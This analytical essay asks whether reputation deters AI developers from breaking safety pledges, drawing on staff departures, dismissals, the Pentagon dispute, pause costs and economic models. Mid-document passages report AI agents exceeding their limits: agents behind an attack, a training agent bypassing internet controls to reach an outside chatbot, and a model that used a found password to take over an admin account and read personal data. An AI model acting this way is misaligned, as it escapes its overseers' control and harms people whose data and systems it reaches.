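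Weng, who had also left to help found Thinking Machines, reportedly returned at the end of July 2026 to lead OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Her return is some evidence that OpenAI's safety record does not keep people away, since a former head of safety would probably care about that record.

Distrust might still raise what OpenAI has to pay its staff. The company gave them shares worth $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a poor reputation had made that figure 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, the extra would be about $240 million, or around 2% of the company's operating loss that quarter. No outsider could identify that increase in a market where, according to Renbarger and Weber's sources, one coding company attracted an intern with a $20 million package.

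Google has lost many skilled researchers. The AlphaFold2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. Specialists in large language models and related systems made up 19.2% of the people who left the company over the past year but only 15.6% of those who joined. Researchers can hurt a developer by leaving in large numbers, and they have done so over pay and the kind of work on offer, but not yet over a broken safety pledge.

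### Why leaving is expensive

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, which usually vest, or become the employee's to keep, in instalments over several years. Someone who resigns normally loses the shares that haven't vested. A researcher with $8 million of shares due to vest evenly over four years would give up $2 million for each remaining year. If the company's value quadrupled, that would rise to $8 million a year. Resigning therefore costs more as the company's value rises, regardless of how the company behaves.

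Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He argued that this made him more credible, because he no longer gained from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, though he criticised both companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* observes that most people who raise the alarm wait until their money is safe. Their warnings may then come long after the conduct they object to.

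Employees of a private company usually can't sell even their vested shares until the company arranges a sale, as OpenAI did in October 2025. Until then, someone who publicly accuses the company may reduce the value of their own savings.

OpenAI used to tell departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. This meant that the people best placed to report a broken safety pledge could lose much of what they had earned if they did so. Kokotajlo refused to make the promise, and said he had given up his equity so that he could speak freely. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the promise.

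A stock market listing removes part of this obstacle, because employees can sell their vested shares once any restrictions expire. dawn.fi's *Claude Codesta vastannut pomo loikkasi OpenAI:lle* (2026) describes the timing of Wu's departure from Anthropic, just before its listing, as odd. But she had joined in 2024, and people who leave normally keep their vested shares, so she may have lost much less than the timing suggests. Anthropic's listing could make it easier for employees to leave over safety.

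### Protesting without leaving

Staff who object to what their employer does can also stay and complain. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees signed a letter of protest, far more than the handful in the table who resigned over safety. They gave up much less by signing than they would have by resigning, since they kept their unvested shares and managers can't easily dismiss a thousand people.

Staff give up little by signing a letter, which also makes it easier to ignore. The letter from OpenAI's staff in November 2023 worked because the board had to believe that the signers would leave for Microsoft. A letter without such a threat can embarrass a company, but its staff keep working.

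A single senior employee can embarrass a company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, though he also said that the risk from current models was low. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, made these comments while Anthropic was preparing its share prospectus.

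The two statements had an effect that the loss of one pretraining researcher could not have had. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged and that the chief executives of several developers called for a slowdown within days. Other incidents that summer make it hard to tell how much of this was due to Coxon. The attention didn't fall on Anthropic alone, and two months later investors paid a record sum for its shares.

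### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Korbak and Balesni showed that employees can also lose their jobs over what they tell outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account, in which he says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR and gave no details, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

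Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. The three fired researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor.

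OpenAI rejects this account. It says an investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter describes. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would have good reason to protect.

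An outsider can't tell who is right, but the researchers probably have no legal protection as whistleblowers in either case. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that California protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. METR and the Midas Project are private organisations.

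This matters beyond the three researchers because watchdogs and journalists depend on what employees tell them. Wang wrote that her former colleagues would conclude they could be next if they worked closely with outside safety groups. If she is right, fewer breaches will come to light, which lowers d and makes breaking a promise more profitable. This could happen even if OpenAI didn't intend it, because staff who don't know what is allowed will avoid some things that are.

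### Who gains when a critic leaves

An optimistic view of these departures is that competition for researchers rewards careful companies, so others have to copy them to keep up. When researchers leave a careless developer for a more careful one, the careful developer gets better at safety, and its reputation can help it hire people whom money alone might not attract. Leike now leads a team at Anthropic, where Vallone joined him. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a charitable funder to help design Claude's character at Anthropic.

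On a pessimistic view, resignations remove the people most likely to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that when leaving is easy, those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses their criticism. OpenAI fits this pattern well. According to Transformer, Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe were apparently among the few who did not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. All four had left by May 2024.

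However, OpenAI had kept or hired people who were prepared to disagree with it. Korbak was still raising concerns there in 2026. The three researchers left because OpenAI fired them, and the company's own statement praises their "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

The optimistic view also depends on the careful developer staying careful. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted safer development, and they created one of its strongest competitors. Anthropic later justified dropping its pause pledge partly by pointing to what its competitors would do if it stopped. Coxon told Mills that an "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. The founders' departure may have made AI safer by giving safety researchers a well-funded place to work, but it also added another company to the race the founders worried about.

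Kokotajlo, Sharma and Coxon, who were among the people who cared most about safety, did not join another developer. Their employers lost some skill, but no competitor gained an advantage. A company that wants to be left alone may not mind losing a critic, though it would mind more if the critic joined an outside body with access to its models. After dismissing three researchers, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. The researchers had urged it not to use their firing as a pretext for abandoning that plan.

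## What it costs to keep a pledge

Developers seem to lose little when critics accuse them of breaking a safety pledge. But even a small expected loss can be enough to make a developer keep an easy promise, so the gain from breaking a pledge matters as much as the loss. Publishing a system card on time is probably a small burden. Developers also took two steps in 2026 that looked expensive: Anthropic turned down its most powerful customer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed their own models.

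### The price of refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were contract terms, not part of its safety framework. But the company had defended them in public, so dropping them would have meant going back on its word.

The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, or just over 4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel it and, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, to shut Anthropic out of the defence industry and invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private companies' production. He had other suppliers to turn to, since xAI had reportedly agreed that week to let the military use Grok in classified settings without restrictions.

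On 3 March, four days after President Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The Pentagon then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

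The ban on contractors threatened more revenue than the lost contract. A company that makes aircraft parts for the Pentagon might also use Claude to write software for its civilian customers. The order allows that, but a cautious lawyer could advise dropping Claude altogether because the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, told a court in March that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", depending on how broadly customers read the ban. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that he estimated the revenue at risk from Pentagon work itself at only hundreds of millions.

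### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue twice. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, set aside one designation. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that openly enforcing contract terms in good faith was neither. She also found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

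On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had not meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for honestly and openly enforcing its own restrictions.

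The majority's reading could make it riskier for every developer to keep some safety measures. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and a developer that sells to the Pentagon might now risk the same designation if it won't remove one of those refusals.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings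 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's win in California has therefore brought it only limited relief. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Unless Anthropic overturns the second ruling, contractors that rely on Claude for government work remain at legal risk.

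### Did the refusal cost Anthropic money?

Anthropic lost some business. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, a summary of the executives' statements, lists a $15 million deal that a customer paused and a $10 million deal that another cut in half. Two financial firms would not sign contracts worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at any time. The executives also lowered their forecast of yearly public-sector revenue from over $500 million to about $350 million.

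These losses add up to a few hundred million dollars at most, far below Rao's "multiple billions". His figure was a forecast, and Anthropic had a reason to make it alarming, because a company that wants a court to block a government order quickly has to show that waiting would do it serious harm.

The figures for direct sales in Anthropic's prospectus are more reassuring. Contracts with government agencies make up less than 1% of revenue, which would be under $332 million of the $33.2 billion the company took in during the first nine months of 2026. The share is low partly because agencies were phasing Claude out for most of that time, but even the original forecast of about $500 million would have been only 1.5% of those sales.

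Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company would suffer this harm for keeping its word. A business customer may admire Anthropic's position and still worry about buying from a supplier that the government is trying to exclude.

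The refusal also brought new users to Claude. About 830,000 of them, each paying $20 a month, would bring in $200 million in a year. If 13% of new users paid, the same share as among Anthropic's existing users, the company would need about 6.4 million new users. At the 2 March rate of US downloads, that would take six weeks. The surge could plausibly have replaced the revenue from the Pentagon contract, although many of those people would have downloaded Claude anyway and serving them costs money.

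Replacing "multiple billions" would take far more users, and the calculation is unreliable at that scale because Anthropic was growing so fast. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A $3 billion loss over the year, or a $3 billion gain from goodwill, would be hard to see against that increase. Anthropic's shortage of computing power that spring would also have hidden some departures.

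Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether Anthropic gained or lost overall. It's fair to conclude that the refusal did not cripple the company and that the outcome was better than its executives feared in March.

OpenAI's contract makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic was punished for its limits. Altman said the contract contained the same limits. If so, OpenAI won the contract without giving them up, and the government punished Anthropic for how it had defended them, as Judge Lin believed. If OpenAI's limits were weaker, the Pentagon replaced a strict supplier with a more accommodating one within hours. Just Security had warned against this. It argued that the developers could have held out together because so few frontier models were available, and that a rival stepping in would teach every powerful customer that safety limits are negotiable.

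### OpenAI's pauses

Keeping a safety pledge usually delays a developer's work rather than losing it a contract. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It slowed the release, and on 18 August it announced that it was also pausing some work on its models. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

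OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with its most dangerous functions restricted. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cyber capabilities.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

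Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September without waiting for OpenAI, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. On 19 September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) had reported that the company was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum, a week after its chief executive had called for an industry-wide slowdown. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first with restricted access. In late October, Mowshowitz considered Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay ahead at least until OpenAI released version 6.2.

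Ramp's data gives a rough idea of how much growth OpenAI lost. OpenAI grew faster than Anthropic in September, when Astra was newly released. In October, with GPT-6.1 shelved and Opus 5.5 available, Anthropic gained 1.1 percentage points, while OpenAI gained nothing but had no net loss of existing customers. Two months of data can't prove that shelving the model made the difference, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if customers follow the newest good model.

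Restricting Astra seems to have cost much less than shelving a model. OpenAI could still sell Astra's remaining functions, and the business it gained in September suggests that most buyers had little use for the missing ones.

A restriction can help sales. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small consortium in April, a security expert told Fortune (2026) that the approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Another expert suspected that Anthropic had motives besides safety. A restriction that also helps the business is weak evidence that a developer would accept a loss to keep a pledge.

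### What a month's delay is worth

OpenAI does not appear to have published an estimate of what its pauses cost, but its run rate allows a rough one. A delay leaves sales of existing models in place, so the developer loses only the extra sales that the new model would have brought:

lost revenue = (R / 12) × u × m

R is the run rate, u is the fraction by which the new model would have raised sales, and m is the length of the delay in months. OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, or about $4.2 billion a month. The values of u in the table are assumptions, chosen to cover a plausible range.

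| Assumption | Revenue lost through one month's delay |
|---|---|
| New model would have raised sales by 5% | $0.2 billion |
| By 10% | $0.4 billion |
| By 20% | $0.8 billion |
| All growth stops for a month, then resumes | $3.1 billion over the following year |

The last row assumes that growth depends entirely on new models. OpenAI's run rate had grown by 77% in a year, or about 4.9% a month. At that pace, the company would take in about $67 billion over the next 12 months. If it stayed a month behind that pace throughout, it would take in about $64 billion. The second figure is probably too low, since OpenAI can also grow by selling its existing models to more people.

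These figures exclude customers who leave for a rival and stay there. Losing 1% of OpenAI's revenue to rivals for a year would add $0.5 billion. Profit would fall by less than revenue, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power. Computing and infrastructure costs took up 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

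Idle chips could also add to the cost of a pause. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in those six months, or about $1.5 billion a month, and it can't cancel most of its cloud computing contracts. If a pause left a fifth of its capacity unused for a month, Anthropic would waste about $300 million. A developer with customers waiting could recover some of the cost by using the chips to serve them.

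Even the lowest estimate in the table is about four times the $48 million a year that OpenAI would have lost if all 200,000 cancellations the QuitGPT campaign claimed were real. A developer would therefore have a financial reason to keep training and accept the bad publicity. That reason is weaker if a pause prevents an accident or keeps staff from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the August pause.

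### Anthropic's own delays

Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause, because the safeguards described in its 186-page report were sufficient. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* later reported that Anthropic had itself delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft.

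The company also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after four models accessed outside computer systems. A test environment that should have been offline was connected to the internet. In one case, a model trying to complete an impossible task found a stored password, took over an administrator's account and read someone's personal data.

These delays came after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so a developer may slow down even when no promise requires it. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to delay, since a thief who copied the model's weights would have taken its most valuable product as well as something that might endanger the public. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how long Anthropic would wait if only outsiders were at risk.

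Anthropic's third-quarter sales imply a run rate of about $68 billion, so a month's delay to a finished model would cost it about a third more than OpenAI under the same assumptions. The delay at the start of training may have cost less, since Anthropic could keep improving and selling its existing models. But it told investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), it also warned that its directors' duty to consider its public-benefit purpose could conflict with shareholders' financial interests.

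### Losing ground alone

Anthropic gave up its pause pledge, arguing that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. The estimates above show why this argument is persuasive. Suppose two developers the size of OpenAI are each considering a month's pause. The pause costs $0.4 billion in postponed sales, and a developer that pauses alone also loses $0.5 billion of business to the other. If both pause, each loses $0.4 billion. If only one does, it loses $0.9 billion and its rival gains $0.5 billion. Each is therefore better off financially if it carries on, whatever the other does.

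If the two developers in this example agreed to pause together, the pause would cost each of them less than half as much, but someone would still have to check that neither was secretly training. Amodei's September essay asks for this kind of coordination, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development by itself.

How much ground a developer loses in the long run depends on whether delays compound. Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. A developer that is a month behind would then have a weaker model to help with its research and could fall further behind each month. If that happens, the estimates in the table are much too low.

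The events of 2026 so far give little sign that keeping a pledge hurts a developer commercially. OpenAI paused in August and gained business in September. Anthropic delayed a new model by more than a month and still completed a record share offering. The lead also changed hands within weeks, which suggests that a developer can recover from a short delay. A pause of six months or a year could do more harm, but no developer has tried one.

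### The race to the top

Amodei answers the fear of falling behind with what he calls a "race to the top", in which competition would raise safety standards. A developer that adopts a safety practice would win customers, recruits or goodwill. Rivals would copy the practice to avoid looking worse, and the developer would then have to do something better to stand out. In his September essay, Amodei again argued that companies can seek commercial success while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes.

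Apple is the usual example of a company that benefited from keeping its users' trust. In 2016 it refused to help the US government unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino attackers. Politicians including Trump criticised it, but privacy later became a central part of its brand, according to Eadicicco and Goldman's *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*. They also describe how Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, did well by relaxing its principles. In 2013 it began letting sellers use outside manufacturers. Small sellers feared unfair competition, but the change helped Etsy grow to roughly eight million active sellers.

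Apple's example also only partly fits AI safety, because Apple was protecting its own customers, while a developer that delays a dangerous model mostly protects people who are not its customers.

The Pentagon dispute supports Amodei's view better than the pauses do. Anthropic's refusal brought it users and praise, and within days OpenAI was renegotiating its contract to bar surveillance of Americans. But surveillance also threatened users directly, and xAI, which had reportedly accepted no restrictions, is not known to have changed its terms.

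Developers copy one another's less demanding promises. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed with similar ones. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Several developers have also followed one another in weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. But when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5 and did not stop training its own.

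## Whether reputation can enforce safety pledges

People who distrust voluntary pledges can draw a simple argument from this record:

1. Developers kept growing after critics accused them of breaking pledges.
2. So the reputational penalty was small.
3. So reputation doesn't deter developers from breaking pledges.
4. So pledges need another enforcer.

The first claim is true of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The growth figures alone don't establish the other three claims, and the step from the second to the third is the weakest.

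### What growth can't show

A penalty too small to notice in a company's growth can still exceed what the company gains by breaking a safety pledge. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose by 77% in the year to September 2026, to $50 billion. If it would have risen by 80% without the accusations, they cost the company about $850 million a year in sales. No outsider could detect that difference in growth, but the sum is about twice the $0.4 billion that a month's delay to a new model might cost.

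Campaigners' own counts and comparisons with rivals are more useful. In the month after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, it lost at most about 0.6% of its business customers on Ramp. It lost perhaps 0.4% of its subscribers to the boycott over the Pentagon contract, if the organisers counted correctly. So the second claim is probably right about the accusations so far.

But those accusations did not involve a catastrophe, so the mild response to missing documents is very weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster. Customers who ignore a late model card might react very differently if a model helped someone release a pathogen. The robotaxi company Cruise had to stop driving in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a single pedestrian.

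Developers also choose which promises to break. If they break only the ones they expect to get away with, the penalties we observe will be small even if fear of a larger penalty makes them keep the rest. Some companies seem to react to bad publicity before it does them much harm. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives three examples. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one recommended putting glue on pizza. Apple apologised and asked users for permission after the Guardian reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms after Vox published them.

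In all three cases, though, the people at risk were the company's own users or staff. The examples show that fear of bad publicity can work, but not that it protects anyone else. Because this fear can't be observed, it can also be used to explain any record, good or bad, so the explanation needs support from promises that a developer kept to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's August pause is the best candidate, though even that lasted only two weeks.

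Reputation can also work through regulators, which the fourth claim leaves out. Grok gained users during the image scandal, but authorities in several countries opened investigations, and SpaceX told investors that it had already lost access to some markets. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models this route with users, developers, regulators and commentators. The commentators can investigate regulators as well as developers, so officials who do nothing can also get bad publicity. The fourth claim is still partly right, because the regulator imposes the penalty in such cases, but publicity helps determine when the regulator acts.

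A developer's leaders might also keep a pledge because they believe in it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers then at OpenAI, treats companies as if they cared only about profit, but the researchers say they don't find this plausible and warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling.

### Filling in the condition

A developer that cares only about money will keep a pledge if the expected penalty, d × L, is larger than the gain, G. As a rough illustration based on the figures gathered so far, suppose a developer the size of OpenAI has promised tests that would delay a new model by a month. If the model would raise sales by 10%, breaking the promise would gain the developer about $0.4 billion.

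To estimate the loss, L, suppose that 200,000 subscribers cancel for a year ($0.05 billion). Suppose also that half of the developer's revenue comes from businesses and one in 160 of them leaves for a year ($0.16 billion), and that staff want 1% more in shares ($0.10 billion). A lower share price adds nothing, because it would mostly reflect the losses already counted. The total is $0.31 billion. This is a high estimate for a broken pledge, since the first two figures come from the Pentagon contract and the Hugging Face attack, which got far more attention than any missing document. The chance that people learn of the breach and believe it, d, is 0.3, as in the earlier example.

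| Change to the example | L | d × L | More than $0.4 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.31 billion | $0.09 billion | No |
| The breach is certain to come out and be believed | $0.31 billion | $0.31 billion | No |
| Lost customers stay away for three years | $0.72 billion | $0.21 billion | No |
| Staff want 10% more in shares | $1.21 billion | $0.36 billion | No |
| One in ten business customers leaves | $2.65 billion | $0.80 billion | Yes |

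The result depends on how many business customers leave. About one in 20 would have to leave for a year before the developer did better by keeping its promise, roughly eight times as many as in the worst estimate for OpenAI. If the promised tests took a week, the developer would gain about $0.1 billion by skipping them and lose almost the same amount, so reputation may well enforce promises that cost little to keep.

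The gain from skipping a pause may also be growing. Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, probably in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If a pause left a fifth of that capacity idle, Anthropic would waste about $0.6 billion a month. Mowshowitz puts its cash and short-term investments at $131 billion in June, so it could afford the loss, but it would still have a financial reason to avoid pausing.

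The calculation changes if breaking the promise could cause a disaster that destroys the company. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, so a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing that much is an expected loss of about $0.4 billion. Even a selfish owner should therefore accept the month's delay if the tests cut the risk of ruin by more than 1 in 3,000. How much the tests reduce that risk matters far more than anything in the table, and nobody knows the figure. An executive who thinks the risk is one in a million will skip the tests, and one who thinks it is one in a hundred will run them, regardless of how customers feel about late model cards.

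Fear of ruin still doesn't reliably make companies keep their safety pledges. Owners can't lose more than the company is worth, however much damage the public suffers, and Askell and colleagues point out that this may lead companies to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. A careful developer can also be hurt by its rivals' accidents. If a disaster at xAI would ruin Anthropic's reputation too, Anthropic protects less of its own value by being careful.

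### Where the chain breaks

A breach hurts a developer only if people learn of it, believe it happened, care about it and have a better alternative. Most of the accusations fail to meet at least two of these conditions.

People outside the market have the most at stake when a developer breaks a safety pledge, but they are the least able to punish it by withdrawing their business, money or labour. Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares six AI governance arrangements, from those for sentencing software in American courts to developers' voluntary commitments. One of his tests is whether the people affected by a decision can challenge it. A defendant can appeal against a sentence, but someone endangered by a frontier model has no similar forum in which to contest the developer's decision to release it. Rost, whose ratings are one analyst's judgment, calls the voluntary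 commitments the weakest institutional design in his sample, although they currently govern the most capable systems.

Outsiders also depend on the developers for most of what they know. Anthropic publishes its own account, last updated in July 2026, of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. The White House signatories promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, but Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average score of 34% on this promise, and half of them got a zero. Customers can't easily check for themselves. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who can't evaluate the software that flies the plane.

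A customer who learns of a breach and believes it may find that every alternative has a similar record. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest safety grade of any developer, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios. A business that left OpenAI for Anthropic over safety would therefore move to a developer with only a slightly higher grade, and its new model might write worse code. Most buyers choose mainly on performance, so few will accept a weaker model for so small an improvement in safety.

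Finally, a developer can change a promise before it has to keep it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a case that received much less attention than the dropped pause. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, that promise was no longer in force. A spokesperson called the old policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision of October 2024. The company later added that its current policy sets capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the original promise also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities, and the new policy lacked them.

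Anthropic had published the change, though readers had to find it in a marked-up PDF. Obsolete asks what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. One answer is that the company gets credit when it makes the promise but faces a possible pause only when a model approaches the threshold. By the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its models had become much more capable, so the promise was far more likely to require a pause. The company had also grown. It was worth around $4 billion when it first made the promise, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a personal blog. Investors valued it at $380 billion by the time it dropped the promise. Its higher value doesn't by itself make breaking a promise more attractive, because a larger company also has more customers to lose.

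### Models of pledges and sanctions

Economists and computer scientists have built models that separate these problems. The models show what has to be true for a penalty to work, but they can't show how large the penalty is.

Askell and colleagues start with the standard view that markets reward safety when companies and buyers both know how safe a product is, buyers prefer safer products and act on that preference, and companies expect to deal with their buyers for a long time. AI does not meet most of these conditions, since even developers struggle to measure their models' risks and much of the harm would affect third parties.

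Racing makes this worse. If the first developer to finish earns the most, each developer gains by cutting safety work to go faster, and the others then have to cut theirs to keep up. They end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they don't abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure make the companies pay more of the cost of failures. They acknowledge that being first may matter less in AI than they assume.

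*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race and adds pledges to it. Two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a developer can be careful, which costs money, or careless, which is free and *s* times as fast. If a careless developer wins, its technology fails disastrously with probability *p* and it loses everything.

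Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones earn it s times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − p, so both do better by being careful if

(1 − p) × s < 1

However, a careless developer that races a careful one takes the whole prize. When developers copy whoever is doing best, caution therefore tends to spread only if the risk is much higher:

(1 − p) × s < 1/3

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, both developers prefer a careful race once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but caution doesn't spread on its own until the risk exceeds 78%. When the risk is between those two levels, developers face a collective action problem like the one Anthropic describes.

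Han and colleagues then let developers make a mutual pledge to be careful. The other developer or an outside institution can slow down anyone who pledges and then cheats. Developers that refuse to pledge face no punishment, but those willing to pledge won't be careful when racing them. In simulations with a population of 100, pledges backed by punishment made careless behaviour much rarer in the middle range. They also left developers free to take small risks, whereas punishing all carelessness suppressed risk-taking that is beneficial in the model.

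The sanction had to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledged and cheated anyway. A weaker penalty from the institution also worked less well. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a possible sanction, but they don't test whether that would be strong enough. In their main example, punishment cuts a cheat's speed by two-thirds, from 1.5 to 0.5, which is a far larger loss than one customer in 160.

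The model also leaves out harm to the public. In the model, a disaster only takes away the careless developer's winnings, which is partly why small risks look beneficial. If the model included harm to outsiders, society would want developers to be careful at lower levels of risk than they would choose themselves.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues do make reputation the only sanction. In their model, developers choose whether to make safe or unsafe products, and users choose whether to adopt them. Users can pay for good journalism, which identifies a developer correctly with probability q, or follow bad journalism, which is right half the time. Let b be a developer's gain from a sale and c the extra cost of safety. If every user follows good journalism, a safe developer earns q × b − c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q) × b. Safety therefore pays if

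(2q − 1) × b > c

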